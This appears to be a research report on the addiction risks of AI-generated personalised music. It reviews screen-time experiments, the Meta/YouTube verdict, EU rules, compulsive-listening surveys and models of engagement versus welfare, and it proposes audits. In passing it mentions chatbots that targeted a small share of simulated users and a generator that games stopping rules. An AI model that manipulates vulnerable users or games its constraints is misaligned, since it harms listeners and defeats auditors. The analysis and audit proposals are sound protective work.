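The best-known estimate of how much use people would rather avoid comes from *Digital Addiction* (2022), an economics paper by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and installed an app that recorded their screen time. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, web browsers and YouTube, which together took up about two and a half hours of a typical participant's day.

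Some participants could set daily limits on their own future use of each app, but were not paid to do so. The feature cut their use by about 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. They would have had no reason to set limits if they had already been using their phones exactly as they wished.

Allcott and colleagues paid another group to use the apps less for three weeks, offering $50 for each hour they cut from their daily average. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. This lasting drop is consistent with habit, where using an app less today weakens the urge to use it tomorrow.

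From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of the use of these apps, or about 48 minutes a day. They used a model of a person who repeatedly gives more weight to the present than they would choose in advance. The limits alone removed less than half of the 48 minutes, partly because people could override or loosen them. The 31 per cent therefore depends on the model, unlike the 22 minutes.

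None of this measures compulsive use in the sense of use that harms other parts of a person's life. Someone can waste 48 minutes a day with only minor consequences, such as neglected housework. The figure is also an average, which could hide a small group with a serious problem.

The share for music is probably lower. Scrolling takes up a person's eyes and hands, whereas many people play music while they cook or drive, so an extra hour of it displaces less of what they would otherwise do. Generated video would be closer to the apps in the experiment. A music service could easily use the same method by offering the optional limits to a random group of listeners and seeing whether they used them. If generating music for each listener made listening harder to control, those listeners would set more or tighter limits than users of an ordinary catalogue.

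People also use social media because others are on it, a pressure that private music listening lacks. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok for four weeks. On average, the students wanted $59 if everyone else stayed, but they would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university leave, including themselves. Many wished the app did not exist but used it because they didn't want to be the only one missing out.

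Fear of missing out is one of the strongest reasons people stay on services they dislike. It would not apply to a personal generator, because only one person can hear the songs. It would therefore be a mistake to treat social media figures as a lower limit on the harm from generated music, as warnings about "digital heroin" tend to do.

### Recommendation and variety on Spotify

Two studies of Spotify from 2020 are relevant to whether personalisation narrows what people hear. Spotify's recommendation methods were then much simpler than its current taste model. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment on more than 800,000 premium users in 17 countries. Half saw podcast recommendations based on their music history, and the rest saw podcasts popular with people of similar age and sex.

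In an experiment on an app, personalised recommendations increased podcast streams by 29 per cent. They also reduced the variety in each person's podcast listening by 11.5 per cent, but people's habits became less alike, and variety across the population rose by 6 per cent. The effect also appeared in parts of the app that the experiment hadn't changed, so recommendations can influence what people later look for on their own.

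The experiment lasted only weeks and involved podcasts, which people choose largely by topic. It also measured only what people played, so the 11.5 per cent figure is evidence that they listened more narrowly, but not that their tastes had narrowed.

*Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) is an observational study of music listening. It found that listening driven by algorithms was less varied than listening people directed themselves, and that people whose listening broadened over time came to rely less on algorithms. People with varied habits were also more likely to stay with the service and to start paying for it. The study can't show whether variety causes this loyalty or whether curious people are simply more loyal customers. If variety does cause it, a company planning years ahead has a commercial reason to protect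 variety.

A generator could push the pattern that Holtz and colleagues found much further, because it could make each song for a single listener. Listeners using a catalogue can only spread out over recordings that exist, and two people with similar tastes will end up sharing some of them.

### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

Companies' own documents are the best evidence of what they were trying to maximise, and lawsuits are one of the few ways to obtain them. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman whom court papers call K.G.M. She had used YouTube and Instagram since childhood, and claimed that features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications had addicted her and worsened her depression and body-image problems. She had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial.

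Her lawyers challenged the apps' design rather than their content, because Section 230, a 1996 federal law, largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The jury found that both companies had designed their apps negligently and failed to warn of the dangers. It awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent, and another $3 million in punitive damages. Both companies said they would appeal.

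In an exchange disclosed in the wider litigation, a Meta researcher called Instagram "a drug" and a colleague replied that they were "basically pushers". According to a 2018 company document, Meta had to bring children in before their teens to win them over as teenagers. The plaintiff's lawyers questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, about old internal targets for increasing the time people spent on the apps. He said the company no longer managed its teams that way.

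The targets are the most useful evidence here for judging a future music service, because they show that a company did optimise for time. The joke about pushers shows that some employees were uneasy, but a conversation between researchers at work is not a measurement of addiction. Meta's lawyers blamed the woman's troubles on her family life. The jury had to decide only whether the apps were more likely than not a substantial cause of harm to one person, so the verdict does not establish how often such harm occurs. It does not bind other courts either, and matters mostly as a test case for thousands of similar pending claims.

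A company sued over songs it generates itself could probably not rely on Section 230, which covers material that somebody else provides. But a song is more obviously free expression than endless scrolling is, and the company would surely argue that the First Amendment protects it.

Courts have barely begun to consider that argument for AI. In the closest case, a mother sued Character.AI, a chatbot service, after her 14-year-old son died. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on the question. A plaintiff in any of these cases would still have to show an injury, and nobody has yet documented one from generated music.

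### The European Commission and TikTok

European regulators can act before a user is injured. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce the risks their designs create. The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024, partly over addictive design.

In a side case in April 2024, the Commission challenged TikTok Lite, a version of the app that gave people points for tasks such as watching videos, which they could exchange for vouchers. TikTok withdrew the scheme from the EU and promised not to bring it back, and the Commission made that promise binding in August.

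The Commission issued preliminary findings in the main case in February 2026. It objected to TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender, arguing that together they put users into "autopilot mode" by constantly rewarding them with new content. It also found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it, and that users could dismiss its screen-time reminders too easily. It suggested remedies including real breaks, especially at night, and changes to the recommender. TikTok rejected the findings as meritless. A company can reply to preliminary findings, and a final decision against it can bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

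The Commission's reasoning would apply to a music generator that never runs out of songs, but its legal powers might not. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information its users provide and spreads it to the public. A service that makes each song for one listener and shows it to nobody else does neither, so it could have 100 million listeners and still fall outside these duties. A site with a public feed of users' songs fits the definition better, though it would also have to be large enough for the duties to apply.

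American laws on children's feeds have a similar gap. New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both of 2024, restrict "addictive feeds" for minors, which both laws define as feeds that select media "generated or shared by users". Songs that a company's own model makes seem to fall outside that definition. Khraishi and colleagues would include such songs, and legislators could do so by changing a few words.

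### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act is the law most directly aimed at manipulation by machines. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that meet all of the following conditions:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its objective or its effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
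- As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation, and it also requires significant harm. Companies that break either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

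An ordinary pleasure-maximising generator would easily pass this test. Someone who chooses music they are likely to enjoy, and enjoys it, has made an informed decision. Even a generator that plays a sad song to a lonely listener as she is about to log off would be hard to prosecute. It distorts her decision, and the words "or the effect" mean that a regulator needn't prove that anyone planned it. But the company could reply that a technique found by trial and error is not "purposefully" manipulative. Harm would be harder to prove, because an extra half-hour of music is not significant by itself. Months of lost sleep might be significant, but someone would have to show that the music caused it.

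The Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability may not protect lonely listeners either, because loneliness is neither an age nor a disability, and it is doubtful whether it counts as a social situation under the Act. The ban clearly protects children and people with dementia, so a generator that seriously harmed them by keeping them listening would be much more likely to breach it.

Gradual preference shift is even harder to fit into these terms. In the example of the loops, the listener never makes an identifiable bad decision. She presses play each evening because she expects to enjoy the music, and she does. The Act prohibits distorting people's decisions, but it has no provision for cases where their tastes have been distorted and they decide sincerely on the basis of those tastes.

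### Rules for brain and body data

The AI Act also regulates emotion recognition, which would very probably include a generator that estimated enjoyment from pulse or brain activity. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes physiological and behavioural measurements, and its examples of emotions include excitement, satisfaction and amusement. Companies may not use emotion recognition on workers or students, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere they must tell people about it, and the Act lists it as a high-risk use, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. These rules would not apply to a generator that learned from star ratings instead, however well it predicted pleasure.

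Privacy law adds some protection for brain recordings. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation does not mention brain data, but its special protection for health data would cover recordings that reveal depression. A recording that reveals only a fondness for key changes may count as ordinary personal data.

Several American states have laws that name neural data. California has treated it as sensitive since January 2025 and defines it as information from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system. Skin conductance might count, because peripheral nerves control the sweat glands. But the definition excludes anything a company infers from non-neural information, so it does not cover predictions of a listener's pleasure based on skips and replays. Colorado's law, passed in 2024, covers neural data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify people, which a music service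 does not need to do.

The strongest action by a court so far came in Chile, which amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. A former senator, Guido Girardi, bought a consumer headset from the American company Emotiv and sued over what it did with his brain recordings. In August 2023, the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete them. A Chilean listener whose music earphones record brain activity could presumably demand that the company delete those recordings too.

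A predictor trained on the recordings could keep what it learned from them even after they are deleted. Listeners who like the music will usually agree to be recorded. Privacy law gives people a say over who measures their pleasure and why, but once they have consented, it places few limits on how hard a company may try to increase that pleasure.

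## Surveys and case reports of compulsive listening

Almost anyone with a phone can play almost any recording at any hour, so if people can use music compulsively, some should already be doing so without a generator tuned to their taste. Psychologists have looked for such listeners with questionnaires and interviews, and neurologists have described patients whose listening changed after brain disease.

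### How behavioural addiction is assessed

The two main diagnostic manuals recognise very few addictions that don't involve a substance, and neither includes music. The American manual, DSM-5, classed gambling as an addiction in 2013 and listed internet gaming as a condition for further study (Allache, Auriacombe and colleagues, 2026, *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction?*). The World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, recognised both in 2018.

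ICD-11 defines gaming disorder as impaired control over gaming, increasing priority given to it over other activities, and continued gaming despite harm, typically lasting 12 months. Questionnaires more often use six components proposed by the psychologist Mark Griffiths. Applied to music, these would be thinking about it constantly (salience), using it to change one's mood (mood modification), needing more of it for the same effect (tolerance), feeling bad without it (withdrawal), neglecting work or people for it (conflict) and failing to cut down (relapse). Many contented listeners would also report the first two.

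Heavy listening alone does not meet one definition of behavioural addiction, described in *Psychometric properties of the Maladaptive Daydreaming Scale*, which requires serious impairment or distress that persists over time. The definition also excludes behaviour that another disorder explains, that the person willingly chooses, that takes up a lot of time without causing harm, or that is a way of coping. The exclusion for coping is hard to apply to music, because one of the main reasons people listen is to cope with stress and low mood.

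Craving is a criterion for drug addictions, but not yet for behavioural ones. Allache and colleagues would like questionnaires on behavioural addiction to include it, provided that researchers specify which kind of craving they mean. People also crave food when fasting and company when isolated, but craving in addiction is unwanted, persists whether or not the person has been deprived, and dominates other rewards.

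### The Music Addiction Scale

In *Music and Addiction*, a master's thesis at Durham University, Hamakawa (2022) adapted a questionnaire on compulsive shopping to music. The first version had 28 statements, which people rated from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Hamakawa recruited volunteers through social media without mentioning addiction, and 249 gave usable answers. Their average age was 28. They agreed most that they listened to music to relieve stress (average 5.5) and least that music had damaged their health (1.7).

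Hamakawa dropped eight statements that did not separate addiction from enthusiasm, and the remaining 20 fell into two groups of ten. One group described harm, neglected duties and failed attempts to cut down. The other described enthusiasm, but included three statements that sound like withdrawal or craving, such as "I become stressed if I am prevented from listening to music". In this sample, missing music was therefore more closely associated with enthusiasm than with harm. Hamakawa discusses these three statements as "conflict", apparently because two labels were swapped in the thesis's tables.

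Nine people (3.6 per cent) averaged more than 4 on the addiction score, and Hamakawa classed them as addicted. But 4 means "neither agree nor disagree", so a person could be classed as addicted by agreeing with one statement and being neutral about the rest. The score also seems still to include the three statements about missing music, since its published average matches a 13-item version with them in it. No clinician interviewed the nine. They reported more unhealthy uses of music than other people did, but also slightly more healthy uses than the ordinary listeners in the sample.

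### Wanting more after a song

For the German experiment in *Craving for music increases after music listening and is related to earworms*, Starcke, Lüders and von Georgi asked people how much they craved music before and after hearing a song. According to Hedrih (2024), in *Craving for music increases after listening to music, study finds*, 81 adults took part online. They chose one of eight songs, including "Let It Be", "Despacito" and "Smells Like Teen Spirit", and answered a questionnaire adapted from one on the desire for alcohol. Craving rose significantly after the song, and so did earworms, the snatches of music that repeat in a person's head.

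Starcke and colleagues compare this with drug research, in which cues such as the sight of a drug increase craving. The comparison is fair, but the result doesn't distinguish a pathological urge from a good mood and a wish to hear another song. The study also had no control group, so answering questions about craving for music might have been enough to increase it. And a single song can't show the slow growth of wanting that incentive-sensitisation theory predicts.

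*Play it, Sam! Psychological and physiological discomfort after music abstinence* tested the effects of going without music. Thirty police officers spent a week with music they liked, music they disliked, or no music. Those without music reported worse mood, worse health and more stress than the others. The researchers concluded that people should listen to music every day, although in a study of cigarettes researchers would call this result withdrawal. The data fit their conclusion at least as well as they fit withdrawal, because losing anything helpful makes people feel worse. The officers who heard music they disliked also did no worse than those who heard music they liked, which would be odd if the cause were withdrawal from a particular pleasure. However, with about ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

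### Rumination and low mood

The Healthy-Unhealthy Music Scale measures how people use music rather than how much they listen. Saarikallio, Gold and McFerran developed it to identify young people at risk of depression (*Development and validation of the Healthy-Unhealthy Music Scale*, 2015). They tested questions on 54 adolescents, 15 of them in hospital with depression, then on 187 university students, and finally on 211 Australian pupils aged 13 to 15. The finished scale has five healthy items, such as relaxing to music, and eight unhealthy ones, such as getting stuck in bad memories or using music to hide from other people.

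Among the 211 pupils, unhealthy use correlated at 0.67 with symptoms of depression and anxiety, 0.50 with rumination (repeatedly going over bad experiences) and −0.48 with wellbeing. These are strong correlations for a questionnaire about music. But the scale overlaps with the depression measure, because several of its items describe feeling bad and the team had kept items partly because they correlated with depression in the student sample.

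One discarded item, a statement that music left no time for study and other duties, is more relevant to compulsive use. The team dropped it because its correlation with how often students felt depressed was only 0.04. A similar statement about neglected obligations was among the best markers of Hamakawa's addiction factor. The two scales therefore measure different problems, and a high score for unhealthy use doesn't mean that someone has lost control of their listening.

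Two of the items that survived do come close to describing wanting without liking. In one, people say they play songs over and over "even though it makes me feel worse", and in the other, they say they find it hard to stop listening to music connected with bad memories. Such songs would count as successes for a generator that maximised replays. Asking listeners might not reveal the problem either. In earlier interviews by two members of the team, depressed adolescents were reluctant to admit that music had made them feel worse, and usually recognised it only as they recovered.

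Low mood may cause unhealthy listening, rather than the other way round. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Music's Dual Role in Emotion Regulation*, gave the scale to 16,588 Chinese students, and their statistical model treated unhealthy use as a result of anxiety and depression. But each student answered only once, so the direction is an assumption of the model rather than something the study observed. Alluri et al. (2022) suggest that listening which looks unhealthy may help some people cope and keep them from "tipping over" into depression. If so, taking sad songs away from these people could harm them.

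### Dementia and maladaptive daydreaming

The clearest cases of abnormal craving for music come from brain disease. Fletcher, Downey and colleagues (2013), in *The brain basis of musicophilia*, reviewed 37 patients with frontotemporal lobar degeneration, a group of dementias that affect behaviour and language. According to their carers, 12 had become much more interested in music since falling ill. Some watched music videos for much of the day. Earlier case reports describe a patient who became infatuated with polka, and a woman of 65 who began to crave music after starting an epilepsy drug.

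*Functional MRI of music emotion processing in frontotemporal dementia* used a stricter definition, which required compulsive listening for more than ten hours a week and a definite increase on the patient's earlier habits. Six of 15 patients met it. Many healthy people listen for more than ten hours a week, so the definition depends on the compulsion and the increase. The patients' listening would not count as a behavioural addiction, because another disorder explains it. It still matters for services such as LUCID's that choose music for people with dementia, because a system that counted long listening as success would score highest with the patients least able to stop.

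In maladaptive daydreaming, people spend so long in vivid fantasies that their work and relationships suffer. *Calling the tune in maladaptive daydreaming* (2024) reports email interviews with 41 people who probably had the condition. A few needed music for their fantasies, and a few didn't want it at all. Most said music made their daydreams more vivid and emotional, and some said it triggered daydreams in a way that weakened their sense of control.

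These people struggle to control the fantasy, which music triggers and accompanies. A survey limited to music might miss them, or might wrongly attribute the hours they spend daydreaming to the songs. They could still be unusually vulnerable to a personal generator, because it could supply new music for any scene they imagined and extend it for as long as the scene lasted, whereas a recorded song ends after a few minutes.

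### Self-described addiction to chatbots

Some people report that generative AI has already intensified their daydreaming. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments in which people described themselves as addicted to chatbots. Maladaptive daydreaming came up in 22 of them. One person wrote that Character.AI had made their long-standing daydreaming far more intense.

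The team could assign 224 of the entries to one of three types:

| Type | Entries | What holds the user | Design features involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escapist roleplay | 125 | Invented worlds and characters | Customisation, several chats at once |
| Pseudosocial companion | 86 | Attachment to a chatbot as friend or partner | Constant agreement, appeals to emotion |
| Epistemic rabbit hole | 13 | Endless questions and answers | Instant replies |

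Of the 197 entries that showed symptoms, 55 per cent described preoccupation with the chatbot, 32 per cent conflict with other parts of life, 23 per cent relapse and 19 per cent withdrawal. Shen and colleagues trace the appeal to what they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which people get exactly what they want with minimal effort and no limit.

A personal music generator would share all of those qualities, but it would have no character who seems to care whether the listener leaves, unless the designers added one. When users tried to delete a Character.AI account, a message warned them that they would lose "the love that we shared". Songs have no obvious counterpart to that message, so the roleplay cases are the better comparison for music, and the companion cases probably overstate the risk.

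Several roleplayers described an urge to keep trying new story prompts. That urge resembles making songs with Suno more than listening to them, so a survey of heavy AI-music users should ask about making and listening separately. Someone who generates 50 versions of a chorus may be chasing the next result or may be a perfectionist. A generator that needed no prompts would remove the urge to keep trying new ones.

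The accounts of recovery are suggestive but few. Quitting or cutting down helped in 13 entries and failed in 15. Among roleplayers, replacing the chatbot with hobbies or other outlets, such as writing stories, helped in 18 of 19 entries. Among people who reported trying to make real connections, doing so helped all four who were attached to a companion but none of the three roleplayers.

These entries are good evidence that some people feel unable to stop and believe they are being harmed. They don't show how common this is, because the team searched for posts with words such as "addiction" and "hooked", and people who use chatbots happily have little reason to write such posts. They also don't show that the chatbot caused the harm, because loneliness may make a person both use it more and feel worse.

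### Addiction or problematic use

Dongwook Yoon, the Reddit study's senior author, calls AI addiction "a growing problem causing many harms" in UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* and complains that some researchers deny it is real. AI addiction is not yet a clinical diagnosis, according to the same article. Critics cited in the study had argued that there was too little evidence of harm or impaired functioning. The Reddit accounts provide some of that evidence, but only 63 of the 334 entries mentioned conflict with work, relationships or other duties.

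Others object to the method behind such findings. *Transdiagnostic or Disorder Specific?* summarises the criticism that researchers take the criteria for drug addiction, apply them to an ordinary activity and so create dozens of "new" addictions. Tolerance and withdrawal may mean little outside drug use. For example, a listener may play more music each year because they have discovered a genre they like, not because they have developed a tolerance.

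Musicians give the critics a good example. Hamakawa cites a study of 25 musicians that classed three as at risk of dependence on practising and another 20 as partly maladaptive, but practising when one would rather not is a normal part of learning an instrument.

Some researchers prefer the term "problematic use". *Factor structure, reliability and criterion-related validity of the English version*, a paper on a scale for binge-watching, describes a continuum with problematic behaviour in the middle and addiction at the extreme. The term allows for real harm without implying a disease, but a badly chosen cut-off misclassifies people whichever term is used.

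For music, the more cautious term fits the evidence better. Reybrouck, Podlipniak and Welch (2021), in *Music Listening and Homeostatic Regulation*, see an analogy between music consumption and addiction but say that music does not clearly meet all the criteria. None of the surveys here followed anyone over time, which is a weakness of the whole field. *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions* reports that a five-year study found excessive involvement in several activities was often temporary. A high score in one survey may therefore reflect temporary circumstances, such as a bad month or a new favourite band.

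### Whether anyone knows how common it is

There appears to be no sound estimate of how many people listen to music compulsively. The closest is Hamakawa's 3.6 per cent, which comes from nine cases among 249 volunteers who were not a random sample. Even in a random sample of that size, nine cases would be compatible with a true figure from about 2 to 7 per cent, and the cut-off is a bigger problem than the sample size.

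When a condition is rare, a survey can produce more false positives than real cases. Suppose 10 people in every 1,000 listen compulsively, and a questionnaire correctly identifies nine of them but also flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 59 people, 50 of them wrongly, and the researchers would report a rate of 6 per cent when the true rate was 1 per cent. A larger sample would reduce the margin of error but would not correct the overestimate.

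Better sampling is feasible. *When fandom becomes a problem* used a representative sample of adults to develop a scale for problematic devotion to celebrities. For music, researchers could give a short questionnaire to a similar sample, then have clinicians interview everyone who scored high and a random selection of those who didn't, without knowing anyone's score. The interviews would show how often the questionnaire missed people with a problem and how often it flagged people without one. Repeating the interviews a year later would show which problems had lasted.

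## What a non-exploitative objective would look like

Even if compulsive listening is rare, a generator that maximises pleasure could fill many ordinary evenings. Anyone who proposes a different objective first has to answer the objection that people enjoy those evenings, so nobody has anything to complain about.

### If the listener enjoys it, what is wrong?

The defence relies on hedonism about well-being, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. The best-known objection comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. In 1974, and again in 1989, he imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone connected to it might feel that they were writing a great poem or falling in love, and would not remember plugging in. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, sets out the objection as a short argument:

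1. Plugging in would not be best for a person.
2. Hedonism implies that plugging in would be best for them.
3. Therefore, hedonism is false.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* cites two studies in which 84 and 71 per cent of people said they would refuse the machine. Their reasons are less clear. In the first study, about a third of those who refused did not accept the scenario as described. Some, for instance, worried that the machine would break down.

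Others may prefer the life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking people to imagine that they were already on a machine and could leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 per cent chose reality when they knew nothing about their real life, 50 per cent when they would be a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and 13 per cent when they would be in a maximum-security prison. The encyclopedia entry gives only the last figure, which makes the preference for the status quo look stronger than it is, because few people would choose prison anyway. Still, if people cared greatly about reality for its own sake, far more than half should have chosen Monaco.

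Bramble replies that the objection depends only on whether life on the machine would be best for people, not on whether they would choose it. To isolate the question of what is best, the philosophers Roger Crisp and Eden Lin compare two lives that feel exactly the same, one lived in reality and one on the machine. In a survey based on this comparison, more than 90 per cent of people favoured the real life. But the survey didn't let them answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say.

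Hedonists can also try to explain the intuition away. Matthew Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* argues that people come to want contact with reality because wanting it usually leads to happiness. Bramble asks how that desire would make someone feel that contact with reality is good for other people too.

Most of this argument doesn't apply to music, because a song doesn't replace the world with a false one. Listeners can know that a computer generated a song and still enjoy it. A closer comparison is a version of the experience machine thought experiment that replaces the machine with a pill, which increases pleasure without changing what a person perceives. In one study, 29 per cent of people chose the machine, while 53 per cent chose the pill.

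The argument is stronger when part of the pleasure depends on a false belief. The hedonist philosopher Fred Feldman has proposed that pleasure counts for more when people take it in something true. On this view, a listener who is moved because she thinks a singer has lived through a grief like hers gains less if the singer doesn't exist. Labelling the song as generated would address this objection.

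A better answer to the hedonist is that the listener should decide. The person in Nozick's story knows what the machine does, chooses to enter it and can program the experiences. A generator that maximises its own score makes many of those choices for the listener, a few seconds at a time. Even if pleasure were the only thing good for her, nobody would be entitled to decide how she spends her evening without her agreement, just as a doctor who has found the best treatment still needs the patient's consent.

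This answer also limits the complaint. If someone understands the system, wants three hours of it every night and can stop when she likes, she has made her own decision, and preventing her from listening would be the same kind of wrong.

Hedonists have their own reason to worry about a system that maximises pleasure only while the music plays. Their theory concerns the pleasure in a whole life, so the value of another hour of music depends on what the listener would otherwise have done with it. Such a system does not take that alternative into account.

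### Why more use can mean less welfare

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this problem mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare an online platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. The model treats each user as two decision-makers. An impulsive self takes the next item whenever the last one appealed to it, and a planning self decides only when the impulse is absent. Kleinberg and colleagues count the planning self's preferences as the person's real ones.

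For music, the model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of a song to the planning self while she still wants music.
- W is the value of whatever else she could do in that time.
- q is the chance, after each song, that she still wants more.
- p is the chance that a song triggers the impulse to play another, which the paper calls "moreishness".

If using the service is worthwhile for her on average, the average session length and net benefit are:

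Songs played = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the part with q covers the songs she wants, and the part with p covers the songs that follow only because the impulse continues. Those extra songs give her nothing and cost W each. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so she wants ten songs on average:

| Chance of an impulse (p) | Songs played | Net benefit |
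|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

As p rises to 0.9, the session nearly doubles while the benefit falls by 90%. At 0.92, opening the app would do her more harm than good on average, so the planning self gives it up. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only p, the value that gives the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit.

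The company in this model is motivated by making people happy, not by greed, and it takes long sessions as evidence that it is succeeding. Long sessions can also come from a high q, meaning that people really want more, and session length alone doesn't distinguish the two causes.

Maximising use isn't always a mistake. Catchy songs are often better songs, and if value rises with moreishness, a little more of both can help the listener. When nothing on offer is very moreish and everything has about the same value, the longest sessions are close to the best ones. But even when people feel no impulse to keep listening, use can be a misleading measure if each item is worth less and they need longer to get what they came for. A playlist might take 20 mediocre songs to produce a mood that five good ones could.

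The harm from an extra song also depends on what it displaces. If the listener in the example is washing up and W is only 0.2, raising p from 0 to 0.9 lowers her net benefit from 18 to 16.2, which hardly matters. At one in the morning, she would lose sleep by listening to the same songs. A fixed daily limit on listening would treat these two situations alike.

The model leaves out habits and changes in taste. It also assumes that people can estimate their average benefit and stay away when it is negative, which is optimistic because people sometimes reinstall apps they deleted.

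### Four possible targets

Momentary pleasure is the easiest target to measure frequently and probably the best guide to which chorus to play next, but it doesn't indicate when to stop. Delayed ratings of how enjoyable a session was, such as those collected the next morning, let the excitement wear off first. But they still measure only enjoyment, and a listener can remember an evening fondly and still wish she had spent it asleep.

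To measure reflective endorsement, a service has to ask the listener a different question, such as whether she is glad she spent the time that way. The fourth candidate is success at a purpose she chose in advance, such as falling asleep, finishing a run or finding a new band. Many purposes have a natural end, and a service can sometimes check success without asking about pleasure. People often listen only for enjoyment, but even then a purpose such as "an hour of music I'll love" is specific enough to give the session an end.

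These targets can favour different systems. The following numbers are invented to show how. Each policy is a way of running the same generator, and the figures describe a typical evening session:

| Policy | Minutes | Average pleasure (0–10) | Total pleasure (minutes × average) | Sessions endorsed next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 6 | 720 | 35% |
| B | 60 | 8 | 480 | 60% |
| C | 45 | 7.5 | 337.5 | 90% |

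A company that measures minutes or total pleasure would choose A, one that measures average pleasure would choose B, and one that measures endorsement would choose C.

A careful hedonist would also count the time left over. Suppose the listener has two hours free, and each minute without music is worth w points on the same scale. B beats A once w is above 4, but C beats B only if w is above 9.5, so her other activities would have to be almost perfect for C to win. C's higher endorsement must therefore reflect something this sum omits. Perhaps she gets to bed earlier and feels better the next day, or values having stopped when she meant to.

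Combining the measures carelessly can bring back the original problem. If the company multiplies minutes by endorsement to count "endorsed minutes", A scores 42, B 36 and C 40.5, so A wins again. The company can also easily raise the endorsement rate by discouraging people from listening on evenings that seem likely to go badly. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar point about regretted use, which falls to zero if a person never opens the app.

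The targets work best for different decisions. A generator could choose each passage by predicted pleasure, within a length and purpose the listener has set, while the company uses endorsement to decide which version of the system to keep. The generator would never train directly on endorsement, so it would have fewer chances to exploit errors in that measure.

### Constraints and how to audit them

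Any score can be over-optimised, so some limits should apply whatever the score is.

The score should not reward session length. Removing minutes from the formula isn't enough, because adding up song ratings also favours longer sessions. Thirty songs rated 6 earn 180 points, while 12 songs rated 9 earn 108. An auditor could read the training code, then give the scoring model pairs of session records that differ only in length and check that the longer one doesn't score higher. The auditor should also check how managers decide which version to release. If they always choose the version with the most listening, they are still optimising for session length.

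A session should also stop at a point the listener chose beforehand, and continue only if she takes a deliberate action. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a break is an item of little value that doesn't trigger the impulse. If one item in ten is a break that has no value and leaves her interest unchanged, then with the numbers used above, her net benefit at p = 0.9 rises from 1 to about 4.6. If she feels no impulse at all, the same breaks lower it from 10 to 8.9, because they only interrupt her.

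An auditor could test this on real listeners by inserting breaks at random times. If many people leave as soon as a break appears, the music has probably kept them listening longer than they wanted. The auditor could also compare the last song before each stopping point with the songs before it, to check whether the generator has learned to work around the rule by starting a long build-up just before the stop.

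A diversity floor would prevent the kind of collapse that greedy selection caused in LUCID's simulation. Counting different files would be useless, because a generator can make a million recordings that sound almost the same. The auditor could use a measure such as the Vendi Score, which estimates how many effectively different items a collection contains, and ask people in blind tests whether they can hear the differences. Listeners should be able to lower the floor, because somebody who wants eight hours of rain and piano does not want variety.

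A limit on preference shift requires a comparison group. The auditor would randomly assign new users to the generator or to an ordinary catalogue, then have both groups rate the same unfamiliar music at the start and three months later. The rule might be that the generator group's average rating for any major style must not fall by over half a point more than the catalogue group's, with no limit on gains. The half-point threshold is a policy choice, and the rule does not settle which of a listener's tastes should count.

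The system should not use signs of distress to prolong listening. It could still respond to distress, for instance by playing something calming that a person has asked for on bad nights. An auditor could create pairs of test accounts that differ only in these signs, such as searches for break-up songs at two in the morning, and compare what each account receives when the auditor tries to end the session. Deleting a "distress" variable would not be enough, because the model could infer distress from the hour and the song choices. Average results could also hide the problem, since the chatbots that targeted 2 per cent of simulated users behaved well with everyone else.

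Finally, listeners should control any recordings of their bodies. A service should ask for this permission separately, work properly without it and let people withdraw it. An auditor could withdraw permission on a test account and check that the earphones stop sending data. It is harder to check whether the predictor still relies on deleted recordings, but an auditor could retrain a copy without them and compare its predictions for that person with the live system's.

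### Systems that follow stated wishes

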